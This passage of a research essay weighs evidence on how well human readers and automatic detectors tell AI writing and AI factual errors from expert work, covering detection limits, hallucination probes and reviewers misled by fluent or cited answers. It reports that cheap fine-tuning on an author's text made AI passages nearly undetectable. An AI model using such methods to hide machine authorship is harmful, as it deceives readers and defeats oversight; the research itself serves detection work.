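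Fine-tuning also made the AI passages much harder to detect. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human ones. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained readers were less likely to choose passages that Pangram rated as more likely to be AI-written, and stylistic features, mainly clichés, accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, they accounted for almost none of it.

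This is good evidence that fine-tuning on text from a narrow target can make a model's output seem more expert-like to both experts and detectors. But readers' preference for the AI passages had almost no relationship with how much each author had written, even though the costs that Chakrabarty and colleagues report imply that the bodies of work ranged from about 0.9 million to about 11 million tokens. Readers preferred the fine-tuned model's writing for 28 of the 30 authors.

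These authors are famous and AI companies train on huge collections of books, so the prompted models were probably trained on a lot of text by and about them. If so, having that text in the pretraining data was not enough to satisfy trained readers. Fine-tuning may have worked mainly by replacing the chatbot's usual style with the author's, not by adding knowledge. That would make a fine-tuned model's writing harder to spot than a general chatbot's, even on the same subject.

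The experiment did not compare famous authors with obscure ones, so it cannot show what happens when a model has seen very little of someone's writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) have some evidence on this in *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and asked it to write two comments in the style of each. They then showed it the comments and asked who had written them. It attributed at least one imitation to the right account for 45% of the 166 accounts that it both rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor could identify.

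The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so an imitation based on a mistaken idea of how someone writes could have counted as a success. Still, the two studies are compatible. A model probably needs some exposure to a writer before it can imitate them, but millions of extra words may add little once it has enough. If the same is true of whole fields, output might look more expert in a moderately documented field than in an almost undocumented one, but not much more expert in a very well-documented field than in a well-documented one.

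The reader's expertise also mattered. General readers already preferred the prompted AI's writing to that of trained writers, although they agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance. Short fiction has few facts to get wrong, so the experiment tested quality and authorship but not correctness.

### The limit on authorship detection

In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues proved a mathematical limit on authorship detection that seems at first to favour the density argument. The proof uses the total variation distance, or TV. Any detection rule, such as flagging every text with more than three em dashes, will flag some share of human texts and some share of machine texts. TV is the largest gap between those two shares that any rule could produce. It is 0 if people and the machine produce every text equally often, and 1 if there is no overlap between what they write.

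It follows that a detector's hit rate cannot exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Averaging this limit over every possible false-positive rate, and capping the hit rate at 100%, gives the highest AUROC that any detector can reach:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, not much better than guessing. With a TV of 0.9, it is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995, nearly perfect. More pretraining text on a subject should help a model match how people write about it. If nothing else affected the output, TV would shrink as data grew, and detection would be hardest in the fields with the most data.

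A detector can overcome a small TV by judging more text. Suppose the best rule flags 60% of machine passages and 40% of human ones, so TV is 0.2. On a single passage, the rule is right 60% of the time. Given 100 independent passages from one source, the detector should flag about 60 if the source is a machine and about 40 if it is a person. If it calls the source a machine whenever it flags more than 50, it will be right about 98% of the time.

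Chakraborty and colleagues replied in 2023 that even a model very close to human writing can remain detectable when a detector has several samples, as Basani and Chen note in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025). Extra samples help less in practice, because sentences from the same essay are not independent, but longer texts still seem to help. In the related task of naming a short story's human author, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

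Post-training is a more basic reason to doubt that TV shrinks in dense fields. Learning from people's ratings can make a chatbot choose one acceptable style again and again. Suppose human experts begin a certain kind of report in ten ways, each equally often, while a chatbot uses one of these openings 91% of the time and each of the others 1%. Each of the chatbot's reports opens in a way an expert might choose. But a rule that flags its most common opening would catch 91% of its reports and only 10% of human ones, so TV is at least 0.81. More training text on the subject wouldn't change this unless it also made the chatbot vary its openings more.

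Basani and Chen measured a similar narrowing with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each word, which is higher for less likely words. They compared 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4 Turbo on comparable topics, and the human essays tended to mix predictable and surprising words more. They attribute this to models' tendency to produce likely text. A model that reproduced human writing exactly would show the same variation, so the difference must come from imperfect learning, from settings that favour likely words or from post-training.

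Two other results suggest that post-training plays a large part in this. Desai and colleagues asked models to say which company's system had written a story, news article or opinion piece. Claude Fable 5.2 was right for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. The detectors cited clues such as OpenAI models' habit of leaving out the comma before "and" in a list, and Claude's of putting spaces around dashes. These companies all draw heavily on the public web for pretraining, so habits this distinctive probably come more from post-training.

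Fine-tuning on a few million words also removed the chatbot's recognisable style, and Pangram's detection rate fell from 97% to 3%. A high TV is therefore not guaranteed, because someone who wants to hide a machine's authorship could fine-tune a model on suitable text. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, this cost a median of $81 per author.

### What human readers can tell

People are mostly poor at recognising AI text, whatever the subject. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people judged whether text, images or voices came from a machine. Of the 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%. In one, 576 people who read stories in Hungarian were right 66% of the time. In the other, people in chat conversations were right 85% of the time if they knew in advance that their partner might be an AI, and 52% if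 they did not.

Results for professional and academic writing were mostly close to chance:

| Material | Judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lumbar spine scan reports | 5 medical professionals | 78% |
| Half-marathon training plans | 6 athletes and coaches | 67% |
| Excerpts of German academic writing | 63 university lecturers | 57% for AI text, 64% for human text |
| Medical school personal statements | 17 admissions readers | 56% |
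| Full-length manuscripts on oral and facial surgery | 20 surgeons | 54% |
| School essays | 60 trainee teachers | 49.9% |

This order is uncertain because the estimates often come from very few judges. In one study, two expert poetry critics both picked out the AI-generated poem, but Ramos's method, which bases uncertainty on the number of judges, gives a range of about 34% to 100% for their accuracy. Many studies that seem to show chance-level performance are therefore too small to rule out a real ability to tell the difference.

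Results also vary widely for the same kind of document. Admissions readers correctly judged the authorship of 56% of medical school statements, and faculty and fellows in spine surgery could not tell who had written fellowship applications. But two assessors for a physical therapy programme were right 97% and 99% of the time on its personal statements. These documents are very similar, and the models were presumably trained on similar amounts of each, so the difference more likely comes from the judges, the model or the prompts. Variation this large within one kind of document could easily hide any effect of data density between fields.

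Readers' everyday suspicions of AI writing may not match their ability to detect it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers suggested that AI had written the book in 35% of the reviews of books about generative AI, 5.7% of the reviews of gardening books and 1.0% of the reviews of books about programming languages. Programming surely has plenty of training text, but the low figure is weak evidence that AI writing passes unnoticed there. Only 55% of the books in the two technical categories without an AI theme dated from 2023 or later, and a book published before ChatGPT could hardly contain its writing. Nobody established which of the books actually used AI, so the figures measure suspicion rather than accuracy.

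### What automatic detectors can tell

The best programs now detect AI writing far more reliably than most people do. Desai and colleagues tested ten models on 36,427 documents from 24 collections, including peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and Wikipedia text. They gave each model one document at a time, with short instructions and no web access or examples for comparison. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts that an AI had written from its own ideas. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents in English, or 0.01%. Pangram's current version did about equally well.

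Models' ability to tell who wrote the prose is recent. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o's accuracy was 55%, averaged over different mixes of human and AI work. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%.

Because TV limits hit rates, a detector can catch 97% of machine texts while flagging almost no human ones only if TV is about 0.97 or higher. Machine writing in these documents was therefore still very different from human writing, even though several of the collections cover kinds of text that are plentiful online. A field that made up only a small part of the sample could still be much harder. If it accounted for a tenth of the AI texts, for example, the detector could have missed up to about 27% of the AI texts in that field without pushing the overall miss rate above 2.7%.

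Newer text was harder for some models to classify. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 US news and opinion articles from two days in November 2026. Of the articles that Pangram labelled as AI-written, Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95%, but Gemini 4 Carbon flagged only 78%. The researchers suggest that newer models with unfamiliar styles may have written some of these articles. No independent record showed who wrote the articles, so some disagreements could be Pangram's mistakes.

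Mixed authorship is also harder to detect. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the prose, the leading models recognised AI prose about 80% of the time. Some of these texts had been edited very lightly, and in one collection the median share of words changed was 2%.

*C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 detectors, none of them a frontier model, on whole documents from five kinds of Chinese text: news, law, questions and answers, encyclopaedia articles and literature. The researchers used six models to continue, partly replace, rewrite or recreate 5,000 human texts, which produced about 240,000 variants.

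Legal text was the easiest to detect, with the highest median AUROC in every comparison, while literature and news were generally the hardest. Yang and colleagues suggest that the fixed vocabulary and conventions of legal writing make machine patterns easier to spot, while the variety in literature and news lets human and machine writing overlap more. Detection also depended on the prompt. For SpecDetect, one of the stronger detectors, AUROC fell from 0.906 when the generating model had only a task description to 0.842 when it also had the key content and genre conventions. A professional who gives a chatbot detailed instructions may therefore get text that is harder to detect, whatever the field.

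In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) studied ten sources of English text and 30 models, most of them old. They trained classifiers on 284 linguistic features, such as how varied the vocabulary is and how often each part of speech occurs. The table gives each classifier's macro F1, which combines how many of the texts of each kind it finds with how often its labels are right. A perfect score is 1. The second column of scores is for classifiers trained without examples from the source they were tested on.

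| Source of text | Classifier trained on this source | Classifier trained on the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Stories written to a prompt | 0.964 | 0.878 |
| Everyday scenarios | 0.957 | 0.745 |
| News articles (XSum) | 0.945 | 0.910 |
| Very short stories | 0.931 | 0.698 |
| Arguments from a debate forum | 0.925 | 0.875 |
| News items (TLDR) | 0.916 | 0.713 |
| Scientific writing | 0.913 | 0.925 |
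| Plain-language explanations | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.803 | 0.783 |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.803 | 0.658 |

The classifier usually scored lower on sources it had not trained on, and some rankings changed considerably. Scientific writing moved from the middle of the table to the top, and it was the only source on which the classifier did better without training on it. How hard a text is to detect therefore depends on the detector's training as well as the text.

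### Whether the difficult fields are the data-rich ones

The Wikipedia result is the best evidence in these studies that detection gets harder as training data grow. Developers routinely include Wikipedia in pretraining data, and its passages were the hardest to classify in the second column and tied for the hardest in the first. Removing the features that measure varied vocabulary, the most useful group across sources, lowered the score by only 0.2 percentage points on Wikipedia passages, compared with 12.8 points on plain-language explanations.

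Other results in the same table don't fit the idea well. News is also abundant online, yet the XSum articles were among the easiest to classify. Yelp reviews were as hard to classify as Wikipedia passages when the classifier had trained on each source, although reviews probably make up a much smaller part of most models' training text.

The two studies also disagree about which kinds of AI writing are hardest to detect. News and literature were generally the hardest in Chinese, but news articles and prompted stories were among the easiest in English. English Wikipedia text was unusually hard to detect, while Chinese encyclopaedia text was not. Differences in prompting are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because El Attar and colleagues had models continue the first 30 words of a human text, and Yang and colleagues did almost the same in one of their conditions. The studies also used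 different languages, models and detectors, any of which could change the order.

Yang and colleagues' explanation for legal text is also hard to extend to encyclopaedia articles. These follow strict conventions too, which on that account should make machine writing easier to spot, but English Wikipedia passages were the hardest to classify. The density of training data does not easily explain the results either, because law and news both have large online archives in many countries, yet they were at opposite ends of the Chinese results. Neither study counted how much text of each kind the models had trained on, so density could contribute to the differences without determining the order.

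Researchers could test this directly by asking an open model whose training text is public, such as one of the RedPajama models, to write the same kind of document on many subjects. They could then count the training documents on each subject and check whether detection gets harder as the count rises. Keeping the document type, length and detector the same would remove most of the differences that make current results hard to compare.

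Such a test would also need to account for the detector's exposure to each writer, since exposure makes a writer easier for a model to identify. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the Reddit account behind 2% of comments from users who had been inactive in a forum over the previous year, but 69% of comments from users with more than 500 posts there. The pattern also appears when the writers are models. Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact model behind about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026, whose writing it had little or no chance to see.

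When the detector is itself a language model, dense training data on a subject may help it identify machine writing, even as the same data helps the writing model sound more like an expert. By August 2026, a detector had labelled 31% of the text in one quality-filtered sample of the web as AI-generated, so models now train on a great deal of machine writing. A detector would therefore have plenty of examples of both human and machine writing on a subject that people and chatbots write about constantly.

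## Errors built from frequent associations, and why machine detectors miss them

Detecting factual errors is harder than detecting AI writing, which can be done without checking facts. Most error detectors work indirectly, by estimating the model's confidence in its answer. This works when the model has low confidence in its wrong answers, but it can produce an associated hallucination as confidently as the truth. Because these errors occur mainly on popular subjects, detectors may miss a larger share of the errors on those subjects, as stated in step 2 of the density argument.

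### How error detectors work

The simplest detectors use the probabilities a model assigns to the words or word fragments in its answer. If an answer has two fragments with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, and a detector with a cut-off of 0.7 would flag it. Zhang and colleagues tried a single cut-off of this kind on an equal mix of right and wrong trivia answers from a RedPajama model, and it classified about 76% of them correctly.

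Other detectors sample several answers to the same question and compare them. This check would flag the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. A refinement called semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning, so that "Honolulu" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" count as one, and then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

Another kind of detector reads the model's internal states. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the hidden states behind many answers they have already marked. This requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

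None of these methods looks anything up. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that several common scores track whether a model's answer stays the same when the prompt changes more than whether it is right. Detectors can also look better than they are. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), existing methods were best at detecting answers that openly expressed uncertainty, which a reader could notice unaided. In one setting, uncertainty-based methods missed half of the fabricated answers that expressed no uncertainty.

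### Two answers by the same route

Cheang and colleagues explain associated hallucinations using Geva and colleagues' earlier account of factual recall. Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Its early layers build a representation of the name that includes much of what the model has learned about Obama. In the middle layers, attention, a mechanism that lets one position in a text draw information from another, carries this material to the last word, "of". The upper layers then pick out something that fits the sentence, in this case a city.

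The answer is true if they pick Honolulu and false if they pick Chicago, but in both cases the model has gone through the same three steps and used information about the right person. With an unknown name like "Brenda Johnston", the early layers have little to build on and little information reaches the last word, so the model outputs a city that could suit almost anyone. A detector that measures how strongly the model drew on information about the subject can therefore catch the Johnston error but not the Chicago one.

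People can be misled by such associations too. Cheang and colleagues give "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as an example of a true completion, but he went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. He later taught law in Chicago.

### Sorting 12,293 answers

To test the explanation, Cheang and colleagues turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 12,293 unfinished sentences about someone's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, completed them.

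The researchers then blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. They labelled a wrong answer as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, and Mistral's totals were similar.

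The table shows how well different detectors separated each kind of error from LLaMA's correct answers:

| Detector | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
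| Probe on the last word's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |

On Mistral, no detector scored above 0.63 for associated errors.

Training the models to refuse questions they would get wrong had the same weakness. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same share as questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). Training on associated errors raised that 28% only to 33%. The hidden states behind unassociated errors form a cluster, which gives the model a common pattern to learn, while those behind associated errors are scattered among the hidden states for correct answers.

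### Where the undetected errors fall

Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by page views. For the most popular group, 52% of LLaMA's answers were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. For the least popular group, 5% were right, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Associated errors made up 29% of all errors about the most popular people but only about 1% of errors about the least popular.

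Suppose a detector misses every associated error and 20% of the unassociated ones. The undetected errors, as a share of all answers, are then:

popular: 14% + (0.20 × 34%) = 20.8%

obscure: 1% + (0.20 × 94%) = 19.8%

The popular group comes out slightly worse, even though the model makes half as many errors there. If *u* is the share of unassociated errors that the detector misses, undetected errors make up 14 + 34*u* percent of answers in the popular group and 1 + 94*u* percent in the obscure group, so the popular group has more of them only when *u* is below about 22%. Improving the detector so that *u* falls from 50% to 5% would cut undetected errors from 48% to 5.7% of answers in the obscure group, but only from 31% to 15.7% in the popular group. As detectors of this kind improve, a larger share of the errors they miss is therefore in subjects with dense training data.

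Real detectors do catch some associated errors, though. If a detector misses a share *a* of them, the popular group is worse only when *a* is more than 60 ÷ 13, or about 4.6, times as large as *u*. Cheang and colleagues report enough detail to apply this test to their best probe at several cut-offs, and to the model they trained to refuse:

| Check | Associated errors missed | Unassociated errors missed | Undetected errors, popular | Undetected errors, obscure |
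|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 100% | 20% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| Probe, cut-off 0.1 | 30% | 10% | 7.6% | 9.7% |
| Probe, cut-off 0.5 | 40% | 13% | 10.1% | 12.9% |
| Probe, cut-off 0.9 | 57% | 16% | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| Training to refuse | 72% | 18% | 16.2% | 17.6% |

In every row that uses the measured miss rates, the obscure group has slightly more undetected errors, but these rows are only illustrative. The probe figures combine two probes, each trained on one kind of error, and a single probe trained on both did worse on unassociated errors. At the middle cut-off, the probe for associated errors also wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers, against 7.5% for the other probe. Reducing those false alarms would mean missing more errors, which could leave popular subjects with more undetected errors than obscure ones.

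An answer that passes the check is much more likely to be correct if its subject is popular. If the hypothetical detector never flags a correct answer, 29% of the answers that pass in the popular group are wrong, compared with 80% in the obscure group. The obscure group would have the lower percentage only if the detector missed fewer than about 0.4% of unassociated errors.

### Surnames that predict birthplaces

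Cheang and colleagues sorted errors that models had already made, whereas Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, built misleading associations into the training data. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. They linked surnames to attributes, much as surnames ending in "-kov" suggest a Russian birthplace. A setting called ρ controlled the strength of the link. With ρ at 0.9, the surname determined the attribute 90% of the time, and otherwise the attribute was random.

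The researchers trained small models on profiles of 10,000 of these people, with each profile written in 50 ways. They then changed some people's middle names to create new people who appeared nowhere in the training text, and asked the models where these new people came from. Detectors had to separate these answers from true answers about people in the training data. Some did this well when ρ was 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose. The same happened with SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing open model that the researchers trained further on the invented profiles.

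Stronger links also made it harder to teach models to say "I don't know". The models refused fewer questions about unknown people. They also answered fewer questions about known people correctly, mostly because they refused to answer them. Larger models, up to about a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), did no better.

Every person in the training data had the same amount of text at every value of ρ, so the experiment separates the strength of an association from the amount of data. Strengthening the association alone made errors harder to detect. The people in those errors had no training text, so a model can make a confident, hard-to-detect mistake about a poorly documented subject if that subject resembles others that follow a strong pattern.

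### Tests on real questions

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They measured association as the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the entities in the question and the entity in the answer, divided by the number that mention either.

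When this overlap was high, models rated themselves as more confident and repeated the same answer more often. That pattern alone could be harmless if high-overlap answers were more often right, but detectors on the two open models also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most were barely better than chance in the fifth of questions with the highest overlap. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the researchers could test only self-rated confidence and agreement between answers, because they had no access to the models' internals.

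When asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The wrong society's overlap with "computer scientist" was about eight times as high as the right one's. Both societies had almost no overlap with Adve's name, so the model probably relied on what it had learned about her profession.

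### Why confidence cannot expose a learned pattern

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument using kernel regression, which predicts the value of a new point from nearby training points. In their simplified setting, every point has a label of +1 or −1. In the correlated regions, 99% of points share the same label, as if nearly everyone with a certain surname came from one country. In the noisy region, labels are random, so a model can only memorise them one by one. The model's confidence is the absolute value of its prediction, and the detector flags any prediction whose confidence is below a cut-off.

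For this detector to work, the model must be confident about points it trained on and unconfident about the rest. In a correlated region where most labels are +1, the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. There are three cases:

- A model that smooths over individual points learns this average. Its predictions approach 0.98 for new and old points alike, while its predictions in the noisy region approach zero even for points it trained on.
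- A model that treats every point as unrelated to its neighbours can memorise the training data and predict about zero everywhere else. Detection is then trivial, but the model has learned nothing it can apply to new cases.
- A model that memorises its training data and also generalises well still gives predictions close to 0.98 for new points in the correlated region. Any cut-off below 0.98 lets them through.

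The proof extends to neural networks only in the limit of extremely wide layers, but the basic problem is probably more general. Learning a useful pattern makes a model confident about cases that were not in its training data.

In this setting, however, the confident guesses in the correlated region are right about 99% of the time, though the remaining errors are almost impossible to detect by confidence. The experiment with invented people does not show this trade-off, because the people used to test the detectors were absent from the training data and every answer about them counted as a hallucination. When a pattern holds in the real world, the miss rate may rise while the error rate falls, so the rate of undetected errors could rise or fall.

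### Whether dense data causes these errors

More training text can strengthen an association. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) invented 50 pairs of people who shared several facts, then trained three small models on text that linked one shared fact to one person more often than to the other. The more uneven the exposure, the more that fact later pushed the models towards the person it had been linked to more often. For Ministral-3, the measured preference rose from 0.01 with equal exposure to 0.56 with the most uneven exposure, and for Llama-3.2 from near zero to 0.06.

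The cause in that experiment was the imbalance between two associations, and a subject can have a lot of text without one. The overlap measure that Wang and colleagues used depends even less on the volume of text, because it divides by how often the names occur. A village and its mayor that appear together in two Wikipedia articles and nowhere else would get the maximum score of 1. Obama and Chicago would score much lower, because each appears in thousands of articles without the other.

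Dense training data can also cause errors when it repeats a falsehood. *Rethinking Hallucinations* found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular myths and misconceptions, persisted when the prompt changed. Errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, were more random, which suggests guessing and makes them easier to expose by asking again. People write a lot about medicine too, so how often they repeat a particular claim may matter more than how much they write about the field.

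The strongest evidence against the density argument comes from a study of post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on about 22,000 factual questions, before and after post-training, and counted the wrong answers to which a model gave an average probability of at least 0.95. The raw models each gave 38 to 104 such answers, and the post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many. These confident errors were most frequent for subjects with 10 to 10,000 monthly page views, not for the most popular ones.

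Post-training also made the errors more consistent. In 68% of the confident errors, the model gave the same false answer when the researchers asked again. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 on the raw models but only 0.51 on the post-trained ones. Cheang and colleagues ran their detection tests on raw models, whose low probabilities are a useful warning on obscure subjects. People mostly use post-trained chatbots, in which that warning may be much weaker. If so, detectors would miss many more errors about obscure subjects than the crossover calculation assumes.

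The closest thing to a replication that compares subjects by popularity, *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026), has an unclear result. It classified answers by whether the model was confident and whether it was consistent. The share of answers that were both was 87% on popular subjects and 13% on rare ones for Llama-3-8B, 67% and 30% for GPT-4o, and 53% and 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But these figures include correct answers, so they partly reflect how much more the models know about popular subjects. There were also only 45 popular subjects, and only Llama's result on them differed clearly from its result on moderately popular ones.

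Chauhan also found confident, repeated errors about rare subjects. Asked for an obscure person's occupation, GPT-4o and Gemini sometimes kept giving the same common answer, such as "politician". This resembles the surname experiment, but here the pattern comes from the question. On questions with no known answer, the three models gave confident fabrications about 90% of the time, and almost every detector did little better than guessing.

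Two other studies fit the density argument poorly. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) confirmed that agreement between samples is worse at catching confidently repeated errors, but found that a prompt that led to this kind of error in one model could lead to another kind in a different model. If the amount of text on a subject were the main cause, models trained on much the same web should differ less. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models recognised more false statements about the kinds of fact they knew more about, which is the opposite of what step 2 predicts. However, those statements were mostly easier to recognise than a model's real errors. When the models filled in the same blanks themselves, they typically gave the same false answer only about 3% of the time.

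### How far the detection results reach

Part of Cheang and colleagues' result is circular because of how they sorted errors. They counted an answer as associated if blocking the subject's name changed the model's probabilities a lot. A confident prediction has more room to change than one spread over many answers, so the method tends to select confident errors, which a detector based on confidence would be expected to miss. The researchers acknowledge that their attention results partly follow from the labelling, and they checked their explanation by disturbing other parts of the model. The link with popularity is not circular, because they did not use page views to sort the errors.

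These researchers examined the internal states of small models only, but larger models also make errors when they have the relevant knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* asked models to choose between two answers and separately tested them on two supporting facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both facts right for 36% of the questions it answered incorrectly. The share was 53% for GPT-5.2 and 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made the fewest errors. As models learn more facts, a growing share of their remaining errors may come from misusing knowledge they have, and confidence is worst at revealing those errors.

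Other signals can still expose such errors. Tong and colleagues remove the word or phrase in a question that most influences the model's answer, then see how the model's preference between answers changes. In one example, the model had to identify a musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. It chose Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart, although Clapton had been associated with the All-Stars. If the model favours Clapton because of "Warner Bros. Records", removing that phrase should give the other clue more influence and shift the answer towards Stewart. When the original answer is right, removing the main clue usually leaves the model with no clear preference.

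On questions about scientists where Llama-3.1-8B knew the relevant facts, this method had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.52 for semantic entropy and 0.67 for a probe. It also worked on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings without further training, but it was weaker on mathematics (0.75). The main version needs access to the model's internals and a second candidate answer to compare with the first. It may also help less with a question like where Obama was born, because his name is the only real clue and removing it leaves the model no useful information.

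A check against an outside source does not depend on the model's confidence. When Tong and colleagues gave a fact-checking program the scientists' full profiles, it scored 0.93 on questions about facts the model had learned and 0.99 on the whole set. The profiles contained the information needed to answer the questions, so these scores measure checking against a complete and reliable source, not against an ordinary web search.

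## How often human reviewers catch errors in fluent output

Human reviewers can use their own knowledge to catch errors, but they often work quickly and on subjects they know only partly. A professional-looking answer may also make them less careful. They may believe it because it is easy to read, or relax because errors are rare. Post-training may also have favoured the errors that people tend to overlook. The density argument holds only if these effects are stronger in fields with more training text.

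### Ease of reading

In 1999, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easily read statements true more often than chance. Experiments since the 1970s have also found that people rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before.

The effect of repetition is more clearly linked to data density than the effect of ease of reading, because a model can write equally smooth sentences about famous and obscure subjects. A claim that is common in training text is probably one that many readers have also seen often, so a popular misconception may already feel true to them.

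Polished text can mislead even experts at first. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues had three models take the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model drafted a judgment in a test case, and the official jury of procurement-law specialists marked it. The jury's first impression was that the judgments were legally valid. After reading them closely, it gave GPT-4.1 37 points out of 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 30, and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, 8, all below the pass mark of 50. All three scored zero on their use of legal provisions, and GPT-4.1, whose text looked most like a real judgment, had invented a legal problem.

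The researchers also asked GPT-4o to mark the judgments, giving it the criteria and a correct legal analysis. It scored them 88, 90 and 85. On the GPT-4.1 and Claude judgments, its marks for style and language were one point higher than the jury's, but its marks for substance were 50 and 59 points higher. The jury had to mark each criterion separately, which forces a careful reading. A busy lawyer who reads a draft once may rely on a first impression.

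Polish procurement law is a narrow field, and models have presumably seen much less text about it than about American or English law. The exam answers therefore looked professional but had weak content in a field where training data are fairly sparse. This fits the view that AI output is hardest to tell from expert work where data are sparse better than the view that it is hardest where data are densest.

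*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study in which three evaluators judged chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted some well-written wrong answers as credible. One question was about an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels that never took place. Gemini described the event, listed its outcomes and cited credible sources on related topics. The study did not compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same errors, so it cannot show how much the writing contributed to the evaluators' mistakes.

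### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Citations can also make a wrong answer convincing. In an August 2026 study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 doctors who work in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it uses. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

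The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their decisions depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported CORA:

| Situation | No citation seemed supportive | At least one citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the doctor was wrong: doctor switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
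| CORA was wrong and the doctor was right: doctor kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

On average, it was reasonable to trust an answer with a supportive citation. On questions that three doctors had rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them found a supportive citation and 66% of the time otherwise. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct, and the doctors did not reliably notice when this happened.

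The drop from 92% to 35% rests on only 48 decisions, and the margin of error on the 35% figure runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not assign citations at random. Doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support for CORA's, so the citation may not have been the only reason they switched.

CORA was wrong in 92 of the study's 736 decisions, and the doctor's final answer was right in 31 of those. If every wrong final answer counts as a miss, the doctors' overall miss rate for CORA's errors works out to 66%. In 44 of the 92 cases, the doctor's first answer had also been wrong, and the final answer was wrong in all 44.

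Citations could make errors harder to catch in data-rich fields. A search on a well-documented subject is more likely to find a relevant passage, so a wrong answer there may more often come with a source that looks convincing. The study can't test this because its 48 decisions are too few to divide between common and rare diseases.

### When errors are rare

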